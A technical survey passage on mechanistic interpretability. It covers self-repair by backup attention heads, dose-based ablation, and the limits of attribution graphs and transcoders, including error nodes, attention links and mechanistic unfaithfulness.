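Ranking heads by growth recovered the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head and guessing gives 0.5. The best standard attribution score, which estimates a head's importance in the intact model, reached 0.665. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups, the growth ranking is less precise than its AUC may suggest. Four backups were in the top eight places and about six were in the top twenty.

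The result depends on which heads the researcher removes first. The study also tested 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because they best matched the name movers in the damage their removal caused, the size of the shift in the output and their depth in the network. When these sets were removed first instead of the name movers, recovery fell to about 0.40. The method therefore detects something specific to the name movers rather than a general response to damage.

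The paper also proves that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b be the activity of a backup and n that of an irrelevant component, both normally 1. The output is

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the push towards the right answer. In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n changes nothing, and neither does a small change to either, so any score based on one component at a time treats them alike. Without the primary set, the bracket equals b. The backup now supplies the whole push, and n still does nothing.

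The proof does not cover scores that compare components with each other. One such score ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in the intact model, and it reached an AUC of 0.93.

In the example, the backup's activity b stays at 1 when the primary set is removed, so neither pathway feeds the other before they join. The removal only changes how much b matters. If a component's ablation effect grows after the primary set is removed, that therefore isn't evidence that the component depends on the primary set. To test for dependence, a researcher has to check whether the component's own output changes.

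In the IOI circuit, zero ablation of the name movers increased the size of the backups' output by 15 per cent on average. Holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model during that ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in their output accounts for some of the repair.

The documented backup name movers do not account for all of the compensation. Removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. So at least half of the compensation among heads came from outside the documented backups. Some of that was probably the two negative name movers' contributions becoming less negative, rather than other heads contributing more.

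Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The study compared growth with repair, which it measured by freezing one head at a time, in twelve cases covering four kinds of primary set. Growth and repair were positively related in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so high growth is a reason to test a head further but a poor substitute for testing it.

### Every ablation as a dose

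Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation releases that opposition.

They studied how four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these the core, and instead of deleting the core's signal they varied its strength:

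core activity = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activity on the two statements, Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or direction r contributed to the verdict, by swapping in its value on the partner statement. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

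E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The intercept "own" is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly r's contribution follows the core's signal. If γ is negative, r helps more (or harms less) as the core weakens, and the paper calls r a counterweight. If γ is positive, r is a relay that passes on the core's signal.

For one counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements has an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. The neuron therefore lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 when the core is neutral, and raises it by 0.40 when the core has the partner's value. After the core is neutralised, the neuron still lowers the margin, but by 0.73 less, which looks like a repair triggered by the intervention.

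Of the 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at doses of ½ and −½. A quadratic curve predicted those results better, so the response is only approximately linear. Beyond λ = −1, it usually levelled off.

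Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the researcher does not choose it. Setting the core to a value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Zero ablation therefore gives 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average over a balanced set of prompts, but in this study its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs. Resampling the value from a statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, whereas resampling from the opposite kind gives a dose near −1. On this view, some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported comes from variation in the dose.

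### Recruitment or standing opposition

The two 2026 papers describe compensation differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes dormant backups that become active when the primary set fails, whereas in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* nothing new switches on. Weakening A gradually and measuring B's contribution can help decide between these accounts. If B switches on only when A fails, its contribution should stay flat until A weakens past some threshold, then rise. If B is always linked to A, its contribution should start to change as soon as A weakens slightly.

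*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Zhiren Gong and colleagues, contains a test of this, although the paper presents it as evidence of graded recruitment. The researchers scaled down the name movers' output from full strength to zero in four equal steps. The size of the backups' output rose by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 per cent. The further drop from ablating a backup also rose in even steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. There is no sign of a threshold, which favours a standing link.

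But these figures are averages over heads and prompts, which can rise smoothly even if each backup switches on abruptly, as long as it does so at a different dose for each prompt. The lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also describe averages over many pairs of statements. To tell whether backups switch on abruptly or gradually, an experiment would need to measure a separate response curve for each component on each prompt, with closely spaced doses near the intact state.

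Ahmad and colleagues say their claim would be refuted by a compensating component that has almost no link to the core in the intact model and becomes active under ablation. A contribution near zero in the intact model is not enough. For example, one neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 when the core has the partner's value. On the fitted line, its link to the core is already active in the intact model and cancels the neuron's own contribution, which makes the neuron look like a dormant backup.

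The dispute has limited bearing on a claim of independence, because A feeds B if B's output changes when A weakens, whether the change is gradual or sudden. The slope alone does not show that B's output changed, because E measures B's effect on the verdict, which also depends on how later components use that output. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the counterweights change their activity or later components use that activity differently.

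### Which backup heads depend on the name movers

The eight heads labelled as backups in the IOI circuit do not all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each head with and without the name movers and found that three of the four name-mover-like backups, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had about the same effect either way. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the slope of each later-layer head's effect against that strength. In the table, a positive change or a negative slope means that the head helps more when the name movers are weaker.

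| Backup head | Change in effect once the name movers are ablated | Slope on the name movers' dose |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | at most 0.02 in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | at most 0.02 in size | −0.004 (not reliable) |
| 9.0 | at most 0.02 in size | cannot be reached |

Head 9.0 is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so none of them can influence its output, and it cannot literally have taken over from them. It may have been labelled a backup name mover because the criterion, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it, was the size of a head's direct effect after the ablation, not how much that effect grew. A head that had been contributing all along could meet that criterion.

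Head 11.2 is the clearest case of dependence, and it fits the idea of standing opposition. It hurts the task in the intact model but helps when the name movers are removed. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the first case and lowers it by 0.24 in the second.

These results are compatible with the strong redundancy between the name movers and the backups. The four positive changes in the table add up to 1.03, close to the interaction of about 1.06 that Erramilli measured between the two groups. This suggests that a few heads could produce most of the group effect, although the sum ignores interactions among the backups.

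Different ablation methods probably explain only a little of the disagreement over these heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement values from a prompt with three unrelated names, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names in the sentence, yet both groups singled out heads 11.2 and 10.2. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, recovery of the eight backups stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacements were zeros, means, resampled values or random values with matching statistics. But that score covers all eight heads together, so it could hide changes in one or two.

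The choice of measure seems to matter more. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the ratio of their effect without the name movers to their effect with them, instead of by the difference, all eight backups were in the top twenty. Head 9.0 is among them even though its output cannot change, so the growth in its effect must come from what happens after it. The weakest slopes are also uncertain. With a different reference for the intact state, all ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could reach, including 10.1 and 10.6, had reliable slopes.

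The slopes also suggest that the three name movers are not fully independent routes to the output. Head 10.0, the third name mover, has a reliable slope of −0.055 on the dose of the other two, so it contributes more when they carry less of the signal.

### Checks for compensation

When an answer survives the loss of A, three measurements help to find out why. The researcher records B's output in the run without A, then repeats that run with B frozen at its clean value, and finally ablates B as well. The simplest cases give these results:

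| What happened | B's output without A | Freezing B at its clean value | Ablating B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| B was enough all along | Unchanged | No effect | Large drop |
| B took over from A | Grows | Drop | Large drop |
| B stopped opposing A | Shrinks | Drop | Little effect |
| Only normalisation changed | Unchanged | No effect | Slightly larger drop than in the intact model |

Freezing B removes only the part of its contribution that arose in response to the ablation, so it shows whether B was already sufficient or took over afterwards. The effect needs to be compared with that of freezing random components, because freezing puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce. In the IOI task, freezing eight random heads after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between samples.

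The researcher can rule out normalisation by recording every layer's scaling factors in the clean run and reusing them in the ablated runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for the IOI heads. The backups kept 81 per cent of their growth, while the other heads' average growth became negative, and recovery rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore obscured the backups rather than creating them. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which tends to change the length of the residual stream the most.

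Varying the dose can reveal a link that a single strong intervention hides. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the two pathways for 36+59, they reversed the sign of feature activity. If a feature has an activity of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on a matched one, setting it to 0 is a dose of −1 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues. Reversing its sign sets it to −3, which is a dose of −3 and outside the range where responses were nearly linear in the models Ahmad and colleagues tested. If Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves similarly, a link between the pathways could look weaker under sign reversal than its effect near normal activity would suggest.

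A better test would scale the last-digit features down to 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of their normal activity, let the model recompute its attention, and record the magnitude features each time. A small but steady drift in the magnitude features would be evidence of a link, even if the magnitude pathway stayed "mostly intact" at every step.

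## What an attribution graph shows and leaves out

The two pathways for 36+59 come from an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph, then suppressed features to check it. Two pathways look parallel if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, but the way researchers build the graph can leave out a link that exists in the model.

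### From a model to a graph

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature has an encoder, which measures how far the input points in a particular direction, and a decoder, which adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to the feature's activity. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features.

In a cross-layer transcoder, features also write to later layers, so the predicted MLP output at layer n is

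ŷ(n) = Σ D(k→n) × a(k), summed over the layers k from 1 to n

Here a(k) lists the activities of the features at layer k, and D(k→n) contains what those features write to layer n. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for their 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku transcoder had about 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

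With a trained transcoder, a researcher builds the graph for one prompt as follows:

1. Put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs and leave attention as it is. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the true and the predicted MLP output at each layer and token position, and add these differences back as constants.
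3. Freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.
4. Compute the edges between features, and from features to the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand into supernodes.

Freezing in step 3 makes everything between one feature and the next linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is then

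edge = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of the contributions from every route between the source's decoder and the target's encoder that passes through no other feature, including routes through attention heads. If the feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards the feature for 6+9, the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A feature's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges.

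The researcher also chooses which output to trace back from. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can start from the difference between two logits, such as the logits for the outputs "95" and "85".

Grouping features into supernodes matters for a claim of independence because it determines which features count as part of each pathway. A researcher may put a feature in only one supernode even if it takes part in both pathways. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that clusters features into supernodes and labels them automatically.

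The simplified diagrams also leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that represent "this is a math problem". Such a feature may well feed both pathways, so a diagram that shows no shared inputs is weak evidence that the pathways have separate inputs.

### Why an exact match is no evidence of mechanism

With the error terms added, the replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on the chosen prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP layer computes x² and the transcoder predicts 2x. For x = 3, the layer's output is 9 and the prediction is 6, so an error term of 3 makes up the difference. A transcoder that predicted −x would also match exactly, with an error term of 12.

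The error terms stay fixed when the input changes, so the substitutes no longer match the layer's output. For x = 4, the layer outputs 16, but the first substitute gives 8 + 3 = 11 and the second gives −4 + 12 = 8. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the corrected model as identical to the original only on the given input.

Without the error terms, agreement is not guaranteed. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded easy predictions. Agreement without these terms is better evidence that the transcoder captures something real, but two models can still reach the same token by different steps. To compare the steps, researchers have to test mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both models and checking whether they react alike.

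### What "no path" means

To measure influence over chains of edges, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target. Each node's incoming edges then sum to 1. If the matrix A contains these shares, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In this formula, A and B are matrices rather than pathways, and I is the identity matrix. A covers single edges, A² covers chains of two edges, and so on. Each entry of B is the total strength of all paths from a given source to a given target, where a path's strength is the product of the shares on its edges.

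"No path from one pathway to the other" means that every entry with a source in the first pathway and a target in the second is zero. Because the shares are absolute values, a path that raises a feature's activity cannot cancel one that lowers it. Cancellation can still occur within a single edge, because an edge sums the signed contributions of several heads.

Exact zeros are rare in a full graph because all features share the residual stream. When a path is missing, pruning has often removed it. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

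Pruning selects edges by their influence on the answer, so it can hide one pathway's influence on another. Suppose pathway B carries 20 per cent of the influence on the answer and receives 10 per cent of its input from pathway A, spread over many tiny edges. Together, these edges account for only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the influence on the answer, so pruning could remove them all. To test whether A influences B, a researcher should therefore look up the entries for edges from A to B in the unpruned matrix and compare them with the entries for edges to B from randomly chosen features in the same layers as A.

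The unpruned matrix can also help check whether the pathways have separate inputs. The researcher can list the tokens and early features that influence each pathway and see how much the two lists overlap.

### A hidden link through an error node

Each constant added in step 2 becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes have edges to later features and to the output but no incoming edges. In the original model, however, the MLP layer computes the missing part of its output from its input, which may include something pathway A added.

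In a small example, feature a belongs to pathway A, gets all its input from the first token and has an activity of 2. Feature b belongs to pathway B and has an activity of 5, of which 3 comes from the second token and 2 from neurons that the transcoder failed to reproduce. These neurons pass on the activity of a. Feature a has a weight of 2.5 on the answer's logit and b has a weight of 1, so each adds 5 to it.

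In the graph, an error node supplies the 2 units, which are 40 per cent of b's input. The influence matrix contains these values:

| Influence on | First token | Second token | Error node | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The matrix shows no influence of a on b because the graph represents the link between the pathways as an outside input to one of them. If the researcher sets a to 0 in the replacement model, the error node still supplies 2 and b stays at 5, whereas in the original model b falls to 3.

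Error nodes can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with garbled spelling and capitalisation, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of researchers from five organisations, also reports that error nodes often block them from tracing the important circuits.

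### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The small example has a completeness score of 0.9 and a replacement score of 0.8.

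The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from non-error nodes, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the influence traced back through two nodes avoids error nodes. In an example graph that Ameisen and colleagues built with 10 million cross-layer features, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With the same number of features in per-layer transcoders, where each feature writes only to its own layer and paths are longer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

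Newer transcoders do better on some models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for two small models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-layer transcoders trained on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The best one ranks the features of all layers together and activates the 360 strongest for each token.

| Transcoder | Model | Completeness | Replacement |
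|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer, *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Cross-layer, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The models and prompts differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes then count as errors. For one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. In general, Ameisen and colleagues could cut the number of nodes about tenfold while lowering completeness by only 20 per cent. That loss is acceptable when the goal is a readable graph, but pruning may remove the feature that carried a signal from A to B.

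In the Qwen graphs, about 38 per cent of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes, so on average over the test prompts, at most that share of the influence drawn in the unpruned graph lacks a traced origin. This does not limit how strongly one pathway depends on the other, because errors can be concentrated in the inputs to pathway B. In the small example, they supply 20 per cent of the influence on the answer but 40 per cent of the input to b. A better measure for a test of independence is the total influence of all error nodes on B's own features.

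Errors also vary with depth. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the transcoder left about 5 to 12 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Distributing the features across layers instead lowered the unexplained variance in the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A link through the middle layers is therefore especially likely to end up in an error node.

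A graph with perfect scores can still miss a link. Suppose the unreproduced neurons in the small example compute 2 − a, or zero if that is negative. When a is 2, they output zero, so the error is zero and both scores are 1. If the researcher sets a to 0, the neurons add 2 to b, although the graph does not show them. Error nodes measure what is missing on the unperturbed prompt, and an intervention can change that amount. A large error share does not necessarily include a link from A, because the missing neurons may respond only to the tokens or to earlier stages of B.

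A replacement model can have a higher replacement score and still predict text less like the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) replaced transcoders with only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, plus a trained linear correction to the output. The resulting replacement models matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoder-based ones did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour. A graph that used every neuron would have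 a replacement score of 1 but would be unreadable.

### Where the model looks

An attribution graph includes the information that attention heads copy between positions but treats the attention patterns as fixed. If pathway A changes where pathway B's heads attend, the graph omits that influence, and neither the error nodes nor the scores reflect it.

In the IOI circuit, this would remove the main link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. A graph could show an edge from features for "Mary" to the answer but would omit how the repeated "John" influences the name movers.

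Ameisen and colleagues give two examples from Haiku. In the first, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. If we treat the features for the second "Aunt" as one pathway and the copying of "Sally" as another, the graph could make them look independent, although the first determines what the second copies.

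The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. But all three letters are in the list, and the graph doesn't show why the model picked B. Further investigation found features for "correct answer" that are active on option B and are crucial to the choice.

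The interventions on 36+59 also held attention fixed, so neither they nor the graph could have detected a link through attention between the two pathways. The agreement between the interventions and the graph is therefore not evidence that no such link exists. The graph also leaves out influence through the frozen rescaling factors, but a change in these factors affects everything in the stream at once, so it is less likely to carry specific information.

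### Adding attention to the graph

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before normalisation across positions, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the querying position and the stream at the attended position. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

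score = Σ (query feature i) × W × (key feature j), plus bias and error terms

W is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention to a position.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carry an edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at every layer and computed edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then splits into one contribution per head. However, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the attributions may hold only very close to the given prompt.

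For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention of a chosen set of heads, made the model predict other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

This took 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads when attention elsewhere was free to change, and fewer than half as many when the other heads' attention was frozen. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate when their attention can change, as in the Hydra effect. Freezing attention can therefore hide a link that runs through attention, but leaving it free can let compensation mask a link. A test of independence should report results with attention frozen and with it free.

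Attention can also be the only link between two pieces of information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, attention heads carry information from the word "banana" to the features that lead to the answer, but one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. An ordinary graph shows edges from "banana" but omits the colour's role in selecting the heads. When the researchers changed the colour features only in the queries of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

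The pairs of features can suggest parallel contributions. If the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one pair matches "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and another matches "name of aunt or uncle" on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. This is consistent with two separate contributions to the attention on "Sue", although both add to the same score.

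A head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so one pathway can reduce the head's attention to one position by increasing its attention to another. The method still doesn't identify such effects automatically. Error nodes also remain, and in the multiple-choice example they prevented Kamath and colleagues from finding out how information from the question reaches the "correct answer" features.

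Other researchers have tried to make attention simpler. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 until only 0.22 per cent of its attention links were active, and it still predicted text almost as well as before. They then needed 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model to account for 90 per cent of a typical edge.

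For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues describe the five as working in parallel, because each reads from the word "large" and writes directly to the end of the prompt. This description may not apply to the original model, which could contain links and redundancy that the sparse one lacks, because training that penalises attention links may also remove backup routes.

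### From a graph to a list of tests

An attribution graph is most useful before an experiment, when it can suggest that a model uses separate routes nobody had thought to look for and identify the features to suppress. To check how well graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between graph influence and measured effect was 0.72, and few pairs of features had low influence but a large effect. These results support testing the strongest links first. They are much weaker support for assuming that a link missing from the graph is absent from the model, because each ablation covered only a few layers and left out changes in attention.

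For 36+59, a researcher could use the graph to find where the last-digit pathway might still feed the magnitude pathway. The first candidates are the small edges between the two pathways that pruning removed. Path patching can test these edges together.

The error nodes with large edges into the magnitude features need a different test. The researcher suppresses the last-digit features in the original model, then recomputes the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction at those nodes. If this error changes in a direction that affects the magnitude features, the last-digit pathway may be feeding them through computation that the transcoder did not capture. In the small example, the error node's contribution to b would fall from 2 to 0. The test also needs random perturbations of the same size as a control, because a transcoder may predict badly whenever the activity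 is unusual.

The researcher checks for links through attention by identifying the heads that carry edges into the magnitude features and repeating the suppression with attention recomputed. If those heads' attention shifts, the query-key method can help identify the features responsible. The researcher should also record features that were inactive on the original prompt, since the graph omits them and the intervention may activate some.

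All of these tests concern a single sum. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record how a program ran once rather than how it works in general. The sum 36+59 has a carry, so a researcher could build a second graph for a sum without one, such as 31+58. If the last-digit features influence the magnitude features in the full matrix for 36+59 but not in the one for 31+58, that influence is a good candidate for the link that passes the carry.

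## When the replacement model computes differently from the original

Error nodes mark where a transcoder fails to reproduce the original model's activity, but not where it reproduces that activity by a different method. Such a replacement model lacks mechanistic faithfulness, meaning it matches the original on ordinary text but reacts differently when a researcher changes its internal activity. An attribution graph describes the replacement model's steps, so it may show parallel pathways where the original has a chain, or interacting pathways where the original has separate ones.

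Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Two programs can sort a list with different algorithms, but if their memory has to match after every step, they probably use the same one. A transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which limits how differently it can compute, but Olah shows that it can still compute differently within a single layer.

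### A transcoder that memorises an example

Olah's model turns each input number into its absolute value. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each input affects only its own output, so the inputs follow parallel pathways. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features per input.

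Olah then repeated one data point, p, whose first three inputs are 1 and whose other inputs are 0. When p made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to p as a whole:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(k × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here k and b are constants. The sparsity penalty favours this feature because it handles p by itself, whereas the faithful solution needs three active features. The transcoder has therefore memorised p, which the original model does not treat specially.

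Suppose that k is 1, b is 2 and no other feature is active. For p, the sum is 3, the feature's activity is 1, and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), as in the original. If the first input falls to 0.5, the original gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The three pathways are parallel in the original, but in the transcoder a change to the first input changes all three outputs.

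The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, reveals the difference. For the first three inputs at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah therefore proposes "Jacobian matching", which adds a penalty for the difference to the training objective:

penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

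Calculating both tables in full would take a great deal of computation. Multiplying each by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents the remedy as preliminary. A transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by using features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which an interpretable replacement should leave out.

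In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match in real models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that closely resembled a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Shared neurons could explain part of the low score, but the remaining features were also much less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. This suggests that many of them are products of training.

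Features for arithmetic may be more trustworthy. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match the neurons used for addition. Removing these features' contribution lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further because their features can write to later layers without using what the layers in between compute. Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that this can make a sequential computation look parallel. The work began as a one-week research sprint, and ICML 2026 lists a version of it.

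They built a network by hand, so they knew its true steps. It has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

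i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four each activated on a different one of the inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false, and set that XOR's intermediate values to zero.

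A set of per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does. The difference is clear for the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, where e, g and i are all 1:

| | Original network | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of e, f, g and h | The inputs | The inputs |
| Source of i | e, f, g and h | The inputs |
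| Value of i if a researcher sets e to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher treats the XOR step as pathway A and the AND step as pathway B. B depends entirely on A in the original, but in the transcoder the two pathways share a source and neither feeds the other. The reconstruction is perfect, so the graph shows no errors, and its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1.

### Why training favours the shortcut

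Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing each layer's output with little feature activity. It does not reward keeping the original's intermediate steps. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the sparsity penalty for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × activity)

where c is a constant and W joins everything the feature writes, to all layers, into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length of W is √N. For four layers, that makes 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The tanh function levels off at 1, which lowers the cost of extra writing further. An early feature that is already active can therefore write the results of later steps more cheaply than new features in those layers could.

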